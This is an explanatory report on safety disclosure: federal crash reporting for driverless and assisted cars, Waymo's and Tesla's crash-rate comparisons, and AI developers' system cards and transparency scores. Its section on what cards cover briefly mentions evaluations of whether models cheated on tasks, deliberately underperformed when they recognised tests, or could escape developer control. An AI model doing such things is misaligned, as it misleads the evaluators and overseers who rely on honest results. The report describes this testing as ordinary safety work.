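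The letter did not name any company or incident, or explain how NHTSA had documented the pattern. The public examples came from local media, which had reported that a Waymo car partly blocked fire trucks on their way to a burning apartment building in Dallas in late May, and from videos that reportedly showed Waymo cars blocking an ambulance and driving through a police scene. Delaying an ambulance for five minutes can do more harm than denting a bumper, but nobody has to file a federal crash report unless there is an impact.

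Six weeks before the letter, NHTSA had declined to require reports of near misses, saying they would add to companies' work. A duty to report each time a driverless car blocks an emergency vehicle would be much narrower than a general duty to report near misses, which would be vague and expensive. California already asks for this in its immobilization reports, but only when someone has to go to the car or take remote control to move it.

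Morrison told Bloomberg that one reason to treat these cases as urgent is that emergency crews do not bring spare people to move a stranded car. Claims Journal republished the interview as *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA has since opened a public docket on updating its 2017 guidance, which covers emergency crews among other subjects, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

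### What the counts leave out

Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars drive, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates from the reports without mileage from another source.

The counts also depend on what each company's cars transmit. A robotaxi operator monitors its own fleet and will usually know about a crash within minutes. Private drivers own most Level 2 cars, and some models send the manufacturer little or nothing after a crash. The manufacturer may then depend on the owner to report the crash and mention that the system was on. NHTSA's web page for the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that a company with better telemetry may report more crashes for that reason alone.

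According to Consumer Reports (2026), Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio involving its BlueCruise assistance system from a social media post two weeks afterwards. It learned of another in Philadelphia a month afterwards, when NTSB investigators called. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but it had not designed that programme to send crash data. If a carmaker can go weeks without learning of two fatal crashes, it is probably missing many less serious ones.

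Better telemetry does not produce a complete count either. When NHTSA closed its main Autopilot investigation in 2024, it found that Tesla mostly received data on crashes in which air bags or similar devices had deployed. Air bags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. Tesla's large totals may therefore understate how often cars crash with Autopilot on, even though its better telemetry may also make them too high to compare fairly with Ford's.

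Before 2025 a single crash could also appear several times, because the manufacturer, the software developer and the operator might each file a report and then updates. Counting the rows in the older files therefore gives the wrong number of crashes. NHTSA adds an identifier that groups reports of the same incident, but it can fail when a company enters a vehicle's details incorrectly. Companies have also labelled Level 2 systems as ADS, and ADS as Level 2.

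Comparing years is also risky because the reporting rules changed in June 2025. A later fall in reported ADS crashes could come from the new $1,000 threshold, the end of duplicate reports or safer cars. Researchers can partly correct for this by counting only deaths, hospital visits and air bag deployments, which companies have had to report throughout.

### Tesla's late and redacted reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla was reporting crashes on time. It had found numerous reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crashes. Most of these crashes fell under versions of the order that required a report within one or five days of the company receiving notice. Tesla had submitted many of the late reports in a single batch and others gradually. It told NHTSA that a problem with its data collection had caused the delays and that it had since fixed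 the problem.

A company can report a crash long after it happens without breaking the order, because the deadline runs from when the company learns of the crash. Ford's delay in San Antonio may therefore have been lawful. Tesla's explanation is harder to judge because it matters whether the company received the crash data. If its cars had sent the data and its software failed to pass them on, Tesla arguably had notice all along, since the order defines notice as information received "in any form". Tesla has a better defence if the data never arrived. Lawful or not, the delay could hide a pattern, because NHTSA cannot group similar crashes until it has the reports.

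A company can also report a crash on time but tell the public little by redacting the report. In the reports it filed during 2025 on its new robotaxi service in Austin, Tesla claimed confidentiality for the narratives, while Waymo and Zoox generally let the public read theirs. NHTSA could read Tesla's full text, so the redactions did not prevent it from investigating. The public could see fields such as what the car hit and how it was moving, but not the sequence of events, which often indicates whether the software, a safety monitor or another driver made the mistake.

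Some redactions are defensible, because a narrative might describe how the software classified an object, which could help a competitor. But it is hard to see how a plain account of two cars touching in a public street could be a trade secret, and NHTSA tells companies to keep their confidentiality claims narrow. Consumer Reports argues that crash details should "rarely, if ever" be confidential. NHTSA replied in May 2026 that federal law prevents it from releasing protected information, even to state governments. It said it would keep reviewing the claims to see what else it could publish, so narratives withheld at first may become public later.

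### Too much reporting or too little

The industry mainly complains that the order takes too much work and that the results mislead people. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, disputed NHTSA's estimates of the work involved and asked for five business days instead of five calendar days. Reuters reported in December 2024 that Donald Trump's transition team had recommended scrapping the requirement, and that Tesla thought the data made it look worse than rivals that collected less. NHTSA kept the order but trimmed it in April 2025. Its chief counsel said the change would let developers "spend less time on unnecessary process", according to Transportation Today's *NHTSA unveils automated vehicle framework*.

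The complaint about workload looks weak now. NHTSA estimates that complying with the current version takes the whole industry 19,208 hours a year, or about $2.4 million in staff time, down from 31,319 hours. Even this may be too high, because NHTSA assumes 9,129 first reports a year, while the 1,304 alleged crashes reported in the second half of 2025 work out at about 2,400 a year. At NHTSA's two hours per report, that would be about 4,800 hours, or 45 hours for the average company. The number will rise as robotaxi fleets grow, and a complicated crash surely takes more than two hours to report, but it is reasonable to expect more reporting from companies with more crashes.

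Tesla was right that raw totals are misleading, and NHTSA's own warnings support this, but the obvious remedy is to collect more information. The IIHS, the insurers' research body that had wanted self-assessments to cover exposure, was among those who asked NHTSA for changes when it was renewing the order. Some commenters wanted total mileage included. Consumer Reports concentrated on missing crashes, proposing that any manufacturer technically able to receive data from its cars should have to identify and report crashes. In its survey of 2,228 US adults in January 2026, 89% said self-driving companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents.

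NHTSA turned down both ideas. It described the order as an early-warning system that is not currently designed to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and said it could request mileage during an investigation. This is reasonable for an investigator, who needs to know what went wrong in a crash and can demand the rest later, but it does little to help a city decide whether to welcome a robotaxi company. Reporting monthly mileage probably wouldn't burden ADS operators much either, since California already collects it from them. The burden could be greater for Level 2 cars, because some manufacturers would first have to build a way to measure mileage.

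NHTSA responded to the concern about missing crashes by saying that its definition of notice already covers information from any source. This doesn't address the objection, because a manufacturer that receives no information has no notice, however broad the definition. The order therefore gives it no reason to improve its telemetry, and a carmaker that wants to report few crashes may even be better off not knowing about them. Consumer Reports' proposal would remove part of this incentive, although a manufacturer could still avoid the duty by building cars that transmit nothing.

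Some commenters also wanted the reports independently verified. NHTSA objected that verification would delay the reports, and said it already looks for unreported crashes in police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. Avoiding delay is a good reason not to verify a report before the company files it, but it does not rule out auditing a sample afterwards.

### Renewal and the planned regulation

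The current order runs for three years from 24 April 2025, so it will expire in April 2028 unless NHTSA extends or replaces it. NHTSA also needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect the reports. OMB last approved the collection on 6 March 2023, for three years. In May 2026, after considering 14 comments, NHTSA asked for another three years with the order unchanged. State motor vehicle administrators supported an extension in *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators*.

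NHTSA called its request a "reinstatement", which suggests that the earlier approval had lapsed. Nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid OMB number, so a company that failed to report during a lapse might have a defence against a penalty. Comments to OMB were due in late June.

NHTSA also plans to make the order a permanent regulation. It had intended to propose one before an earlier version of the order expired in April 2026, according to Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, but on 31 July it was still drafting the proposal. It has withdrawn a separate plan from January 2025 for a voluntary programme of reporting and public disclosure, as Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reported. Federal standards for how well an ADS must drive are further away. Morrison wants to finish them before the end of Trump's term, but NHTSA has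 not yet issued a proposed rule, and Sidley doubts in *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) that they will be ready in time.

A regulation would make the reporting duty harder to weaken quietly. NHTSA raised the thresholds in 2025 with a new order signed by its chief counsel, but to change a regulation it would normally have to publish a proposal and answer public comments. Drafting the regulation also gives critics another chance to ask for mileage and wider reporting of missed crashes, since NHTSA has said the public may be able to comment then on the order's scope. NHTSA might use the same process to narrow what states collect. It wants consistent federal requirements to replace what it calls an onerous patchwork of state rules, and it already encourages states to align their reporting with its own, which doesn't cover mileage, hard braking or immobilized vehicles.

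## Crash rates published by Waymo and Tesla

NHTSA collects crash reports without mileage, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate only if the company volunteers how far its cars drove. Waymo and Tesla both publish their mileage and conclude that their cars crash far less often than human drivers do. Waymo publishes the crashes, miles and human benchmark behind its rates, and outside researchers reached a similar conclusion by another method. Tesla publishes totals for a system that a human supervises. In its best-known claim, Tesla compares cars using that system with the average American car, which is older and covers a different mix of roads.

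### How Waymo builds its comparison

Waymo says its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Waymo calls these "rider-only" miles, although the cars were empty for many of them.

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that NHTSA requires, so it has less discretion over them than it had over its disengagement counts. A file on Waymo's website lists each crash's federal report number and the severity groups Waymo put it in, and anyone can look up the report and dispute the grouping. Waymo requests the police report for the worst crashes and counts a crash as serious if police recorded a death or an incapacitating injury. It counts crashes regardless of fault, so a crash in which another driver hits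 a robotaxi at a red light counts the same as one in which the robotaxi runs the light.

The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes and traffic estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Because some neighbourhoods are more dangerous than others, Waymo divides each city into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by how much Waymo drives there. If *w*ᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles in cell *i* and *r*ᵢ is the human crash rate there, the benchmark is

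*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ.

This estimates how often average human drivers would crash if they drove where Waymo does. It does not adjust for time of day, because the traffic data are annual averages.

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo adjusts the injury crash rate for human drivers upward to account for them. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons slightly unfavorable to Waymo.

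Waymo shows 95% confidence intervals on its charts. The ranges below are approximate. They come from applying the Poisson method in the AutoX example to crash counts inferred from Waymo's percentages, with the human rate assumed to be exact.

| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
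| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The most impressive figure, Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes, is also the least certain, because two more such crashes would have lowered it to 91%. Carscoops reported the 95% in *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Waymo's peer-reviewed figure at 56.7 million miles was 85%, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The increase since then may reflect better driving or chance.

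Without the correction for unreported crashes, the injury reduction would still be about 74%. The reduction varies by type of crash, from 96% at intersections to 48% for rear-end collisions.

Waymo's comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car's behaviour contributed, because police data don't count untouched vehicles either. It covers only surface streets, so it doesn't measure how safely Waymo's cars drive on freeways. It also pools every software version since the service began, so a bad update could take a while to show up in data covering 271 million miles.

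### IIHS counts the crashes again

IIHS, the insurers' research body, did its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal reports on several companies' Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads or with a human driving, incidents that weren't really crashes (such as the arm of a parking gate hitting a car), and two that had no usable narrative, which left 736.

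Next they read each narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the incidents. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which had driven about 50 million miles. Those cars therefore had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The Waymo rate was 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

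The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count. Counting all 372 crashes of driverless Waymos in the sample would have put Waymo's rate more than 80% above the human rate, while counting only the 25 definite yeses would have put it 88% below. Teoh and colleagues also counted the maybes, which raised Waymo's rate. They checked their coding against the federal data, which showed signs of police involvement in 68% of the definite cases and 16% of the rejected ones.

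Their results for individual cities are less uniform. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, though Waymo had just two crashes there. The study also has too few crashes involving cyclists for a precise comparison. Waymo had three, and the data are consistent with anything from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate.

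In San Francisco, Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers depends on the benchmark, with IIHS's figures implying 76% and Waymo's 90%. IIHS used human crashes from the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the streets its cars use. Even before the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's injury rate for human drivers in the city is more than three times IIHS's. Waymo's approach seems the better match for dense city driving, but its cars' current injury rate in San Francisco would still be about 47% lower than IIHS's rate for human drivers.

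Empty cars explain part of the reduction in injuries, since 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos had nobody inside. They can't explain much of the reduction in airbag deployments, because Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside.

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other robotaxi company publishes the necessary mileage. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present data "isn't good enough" to continuously monitor a large expansion. Having three researchers read every crash narrative won't work for much longer either.

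### What insurers still want

Insurers can't price risk from a crash rate alone, because they also need to know what a crash will cost and who will pay. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) says insurers still need credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses and on repair costs before they can price automated miles differently, Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*. A robotaxi might crash less often than an ordinary car but cost more per crash, since a light knock can break an expensive sensor.

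The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over about 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Compared with human drivers in recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the difference. But the study doesn't give other insurers the records they would need to set their own prices. *Statement of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies* (2026), made to the Senate, says that "legitimate questions remain" about industry-reported data and backs a bill that would make companies report their mileage.

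### Tesla's miles between collisions

Tesla's main figures cover Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system. They therefore measure how a human and a computer drive together, and are weak evidence of how the computer would drive alone.

Tesla published a more detailed safety page in November 2025, a few weeks after Waymo's co-chief executive called on companies to release more data, according to O'Kane (2025), in *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. The page separated FSD from Autopilot for the first time, and defined major and minor collisions, as Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet* reported. In February 2026 Tesla updated its North American figures to 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*.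 Internet Info Agency (2026) gave the full comparison:

| Who is driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD on | 5.3 million |
| Tesla driven manually, active safety features on | 2.18 million |
| Tesla driven manually, without those features | 860,000 |
| US average | 660,000 |

With 830 collisions, chance has little effect on the estimate, and the 95% range is roughly 5.0 to 5.7 million miles between collisions. FSD's advantage depends much more on the comparison, because it goes eight times as far between major collisions as the average American car but only 2.4 times as far as a manually driven Tesla with active safety features on. Much of the headline advantage therefore comes from the cars, their owners and features that work without FSD.

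Tesla also appears to have compared different kinds of crashes. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal cited a Reuters investigation and wrote that Tesla counted its own crashes when an airbag deployed but used federal data on crashes in which a vehicle needed a tow. The federal towing data include many milder crashes, and Tesla could have used federal airbag data instead. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* also points out that the average American car is more than 12 years old, and calls Tesla's report "marketing puffery".

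Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at impact or in the five seconds before, while NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers towards a barrier and the driver takes control six seconds before impact, Tesla counts the crash under manual driving, the category it compares FSD against. Tesla also collects its crash data over mobile networks, so a crash that destroys the car's transmitter may not be counted.

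### How freeways can make a system look safer

The following figures are invented. Suppose that both human drivers and an automated system have one crash per million miles on freeways and five per million on other roads. The system is no safer than a human anywhere. But its owners mostly switch it on for freeways, while ordinary drivers do most of their driving elsewhere:

| Over 100 million miles | Freeway miles | Freeway crashes | Other miles | Other crashes | Total crashes |
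|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated system | 80 million | 80 | 20 million | 100 | 180 |
| Human drivers | 35 million | 35 | 65 million | 325 | 360 |

The system has half as many crashes, so its maker could truthfully advertise twice as many miles between crashes. Comparing the two separately on each type of road would show no difference.

Road mix probably explains some of Tesla's advantage, though not all of it. Shaikh (2026), in *Tesla Reveals Supervised FSD Has Driven Over 8.2 Billion Miles*, reported that just over 3 billion of FSD's miles were in cities. Tesla claimed "7X" fewer major collisions overall and "5X" fewer collisions off the highway. The second figure excludes highway miles, but the US average still includes older cars, and drivers can still take over from FSD at the hardest junctions.

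Noah Goodall, a civil engineer, tried to correct Tesla's earlier Autopilot figures for road type and driver age, and most of the apparent advantage disappeared. Young drivers crash more, and Tesla owners probably include fewer of them than the driving public does. His result is for an older system and doesn't apply to FSD. Goodall told The Verge that FSD seemed on the surface to be doing fairly well, but that he had "very little faith in these numbers because of Tesla's past deceptions".

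Tesla's claims have also varied with its method. According to the senators' letter, its finance chief and its board chair called a car using FSD ten times safer than a human-driven one. In a chart based on a revised method, Musk claimed 85% fewer crashes, which would make the car nearly seven times safer.

The European figures Tesla published in 2026 use a better comparison. They compare FSD with manually driven Teslas that had active safety features on, in the same five countries and from the date each country approved FSD, according to zecar. This removes most of the difference in vehicle age, but drivers still choose when to switch FSD on. A later version covered about 70,000 users up to 24 August, EVWire reported. Regulators could help outsiders check the claims, but *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) reports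 that they have kept Tesla's safety data secret under pressure from the company.

Tesla's critics can make similar mistakes. Fortune (2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles driven by Tesla's robotaxis in Austin by their 14 reported crashes, and got one crash every 57,000 miles. It compared this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for human drivers, which made the robotaxis' crash rate look four times as high. But companies must report robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver might never report. If only 22% of the 14 crashes were comparable, as in IIHS's sample, the rate would be about one every 260,000 miles. This correction is crude because NHTSA had already raised its reporting threshold by then, but it's large enough to make the fourfold gap doubtful.

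### The RAVE checklist

Researchers have tried to agree on how to make such comparisons. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) sets out 15 recommendations for retrospective studies of automated vehicles, grouped under quality and validity, transparency, and interpretation. Seven of its 15 authors worked for self-driving developers, including four at Waymo and none at Tesla. The others came from IIHS, universities, insurers and a German accident research company.

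According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), the checklist calls for researchers to match crashes and mileage by place, road type and operating conditions. It also recommends using crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. One of its examples compares two systems that each go 250,000 miles further between crashes than their benchmark. Going from 750,000 miles to a million cuts the crash rate by 25%, while going from 250,000 to 500,000 cuts it by half.

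Under the checklist's three headings, the two companies compare as follows:

| | Waymo | Tesla in North America |
|---|---|---|
| Validity: crashes | Similar outcomes, with a correction for unreported injuries | Airbag crashes against tow-away crashes, by Reuters' account |
| Validity: roads | Matches small areas of each city and excludes freeways | Separates off-highway driving, but does not match places |
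| Validity: vehicles | All passenger vehicles | Older average US cars, or manually driven Teslas |
| Transparency | Lists individual crashes and miles by area | Publishes totals and a description of its method |
| Interpretation | Limits its claim to the cities where it operates | Credits FSD with differences that cars and drivers may explain |

### Waymo's researchers study their own product

Waymo employees wrote most of the research behind the company's figures, and they have a stake in the result. Peer review is a limited check, because reviewers can criticise a method but don't normally inspect a company's driving logs.

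In June 2025, Waymo (2025) refocused its data page on the most severe outcomes. This change probably also favoured Waymo, because IIHS found a smaller reduction for all police-reportable crashes than for injury crashes. There are good reasons to care most about severe crashes, though, and comparisons for minor ones remain in the downloads.

Outsiders can still check Waymo's arithmetic. They can match its crashes to the federal reports, rebuild the benchmark from its files, move a doubtful crash into another category, and recalculate the percentages and intervals. They can't do this with Tesla's totals, and Tesla's redactions in the federal reports make its individual crashes harder to study. IIHS also reached its result using its own benchmark and its own reading of the crashes, although Teoh and Kidd had worked with Waymo's researchers on the RAVE checklist.

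The mileage is harder to check because IIHS took it from Waymo, and California's new monthly reports will also rely on the company's figures. But the reduction in injury crashes would disappear only if Waymo had overstated its miles more than fivefold, and an error that large would be hard to hide. A smaller error could still change the findings for a single city or a rare type of crash.

### Why the data can't yet settle deaths

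Waymo doesn't publish a separate fatality rate. It says it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a significant difference from human drivers. In the IIHS study, human drivers in those urban areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one every 45 million miles. At that rate, they would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, which is why a difference would be hard to detect.

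With six expected, only zero or one would be convincing evidence of a lower rate. The chance of seeing so few if Waymo were no safer than a human is

e^(−6)(1 + 6) ≈ 0.017,

while the chance of seeing two or fewer is about 6%, too high for the usual 95% standard. Now suppose that Waymo really does halve the rate, so that it should expect three. It would have only a 20% chance of recording zero or one:

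e^(−3)(1 + 3) ≈ 0.20.

So even a system that prevented half of all fatal crashes would probably fail the test at this mileage. It would need about 1.2 billion miles, more than four times what Waymo has driven, to have an 80% chance of passing, and its software would have changed many times over that distance.

Tesla has more than enough miles with FSD to estimate a crash rate, but more miles can't correct for the effect of the supervising driver, the choice of roads, or crashes for which its cars fail to transmit data.

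## Which AI models get a system card, and what it contains

Outsiders can check Waymo's crash counts against federal reports, but no comparable record exists for AI models. The system card, if the developer wrote one, is the fullest public account of safety for most models.

### From two pages to 30,000 words

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in their 2019 paper *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wanted developers to release each machine-learning model with a one- or two-page record of its purpose, its test results and the uses it was unfit for. They also wanted the results broken down by group, because an overall average can hide differences between groups. A face-analysis model that is right 95% of the time might be wrong much more often about older women.

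The format suits a model built for one task. In November 2026 OpenAI published a card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images, including previously unidentified ones. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), including Mitchell, welcomed the card in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. Platforms had been relying on fewer than a handful of such classifiers, and the makers had published little evidence that those classifiers worked.

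A general-purpose model does many jobs, so a short list of error rates can't describe it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a much longer system card, which covered dangerous advice and the safeguards against it. Cards have grown a great deal since. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) gathered 22 model and system cards containing about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, which would take roughly two hours to read.

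### What companies promised to publish

At the White House in July 2023, before any law required it, Google and other leading AI developers promised to publish safety reports for every major public release more powerful than the state of the art at the time. The reports were to cover the company's safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, according to Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.

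Companies made a similar promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They also agreed to explain how outsiders such as governments and academics were involved in assessing their models. They could withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Sixteen companies signed and four joined later. By December 2025, 12 had published the promised safety frameworks, according to the evaluation group METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

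Neither promise set a deadline for reporting on a particular model. The White House promise covered only models beyond the state of the art, and each company decided whether a model qualified. A company could therefore publish late, or not at all, without clearly breaking its promise.

### Release dates and card dates

Several companies used that room in 2025:

| Model | Release | Documentation | Company's explanation |
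|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | Early 2025 | System card weeks later | Not known |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | First card on 16 April | Report "forthcoming"; full reports only after the experimental stage |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No card at launch | "Not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Card dated 20 August | Not known |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Short update to the GPT-5 card, same day | Safeguards largely unchanged |
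| GPT-5.6 | July 2026, after a June preview | System cards for both | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | System card of about 28,000 words | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Cards for both | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Autumn 2026 | Card dated 13 October, and a separate safety report | |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Announced 28 October 2026, general release 10 November | Not on Google's list of cards on 23 November | Not known |

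Google described Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model yet. On 2 April 2025 a spokesperson told *Fortune* that the company had tested the model before release, so Google apparently had unpublished results. It published the card two weeks later. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted a governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

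*Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) explained that Google published full technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage. Google applied the same distinction to Gemini 2.0 Pro, which has no entry in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, only a footnote saying it was released "as an experimental model only". Waiting for a finished model before writing a long report is reasonable because the results may change, but "experimental" describes the company's plans for a model, not who can use it. The public could use Gemini 2.5 Pro from March.

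In the introduction to the first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised regular additional reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". Google updated the card within a month, on 9 May, and replaced that sentence with a general statement that it might update cards from time to time. It later published longer safety reports, but a reader who saw only the May version would not have known about the earlier promise.

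OpenAI gave a different explanation for GPT-4.1, with a spokesperson telling TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model" (republished by AllSides, 2025). This is a fair reading of the White House promise, since OpenAI claimed only that GPT-4.1 beat some of its existing models on certain tests. It's less convincing as an account of risk, because a cheaper model can reach more people than the most powerful one and may have weaker safeguards. OpenAI first offered GPT-4.1 only to software developers, but added it to ChatGPT for paying subscribers a month later.

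xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and the date on xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is six weeks later. The card is marked "last updated", so an earlier version may have existed. In the card, xAI wrote that it was committed to reducing the risks of its models because they "push the frontier", so it could not have used OpenAI's excuse.

The record for the large American developers looks better in 2026, when California began to require some of this material. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index, lists cards for 28 models from April 2025 to September 2026, including models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Mistral. Like NHTSA's index of self-assessments, though, it lists only published documents, so models without a card are missing.

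Gemini 4 Carbon may be an exception to the improvement. Google announced it as its strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity capabilities, in Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026) dates its general release to 10 November. Google's list of cards still had no entry for it 13 days later, though the list may have been out of date or Google may have documented Carbon elsewhere.

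Google's list also doesn't reliably show whether cards were published on time, because it gives only one date per model, usually that of an update. Its date for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 27 June 2025, three months after the release and ten weeks after the first card, so a reader relying on the list would think Google published the card later than it did. For another model, the date of an update could hide the fact that the first card was late.

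Chinese developers publish far less. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results available by launch, and no safety disclosure of any kind for 813, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested some of these privately. The count also gives equal weight to every release, including small or outdated models that hardly need a long system card, so it isn't comparable with a record of American flagships. Still, nine in 857 is very low, and the companies include Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose models people use worldwide.

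### What a card covers

Developers agree on the broad subjects of a card but give them very different amounts of space. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documentation for five models from late 2025 and earlier. OpenAI's material on GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations, including attempts by several outside organisations to make the model misbehave. Anthropic's material on Claude 4.5 gave the most detail about how the whole system behaved, such as whether the model cheated on its tasks. xAI concentrated on whether Grok 4.1 refused harmful requests, while Meta gave more space to Llama 4's environmental footprint and how to adapt the model.

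Google's coverage has expanded since its thin card of April 2025. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. It assesses whether the model could help people build weapons, attack computer networks or manipulate others, and whether it could escape its developers' control. It has a section on independent testing for each kind of misuse, and another on whether the model recognised tests and deliberately underperformed in them.

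xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) likewise covers weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of control. xAI apparently had no results on whether its models could automate AI research, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticised this gap. Campsie and colleagues called the documentation for Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, the first extensive documentation for any Grok model.

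A long card can also leave out something the company has promised. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework that committed it to rating each new model from one to three on four risks, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra with system cards that contained none of these ratings. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under an older framework, and gave Astra the highest possible rating for cyberattack ability. The Midas Project, a watchdog that accuses OpenAI of breaking California law, says the older framework has no loss-of-control category. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law.

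Cards are hard to compare because they differ in what they cover and how they label it. Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found 947 different section titles. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. More than 90% of the cards described the model's architecture, but only about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially.

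### Scores for disclosure

Researchers have tried to score all this documentation. The longest-running effort is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. The most recent edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a specific disclosure such as the main sources of a model's training data or the computing power used to train it. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored highest, at 95, while xAI and Midjourney, an image-generation company, tied for lowest, at 14.

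The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the rise and fall partly reflect changes in how the researchers measured transparency. In 2024 they asked companies to submit their own reports, and each disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. For 2025 the researchers revised the indicators and made several harder to satisfy, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). They also added companies such as xAI, which lowered the average.

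Comparing each company's score with its own earlier score removes the effect of the new entrants. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5 and Google 6, and stricter indicators could easily account for changes that small. OpenAI lost 14 points and Mistral 37. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reported that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Drops as large as Meta's and Mistral's are hard to explain by the indicators alone. The clearest evidence of a real decline is a company no longer publishing facts it once disclosed. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although it still scored well above average.

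Companies also score considerably higher when they prepare their own reports for the index. Six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, didn't do so in 2025, so the researchers looked for the information themselves. A low score may therefore mean that a company withheld information, or that it didn't compile what it had already published.
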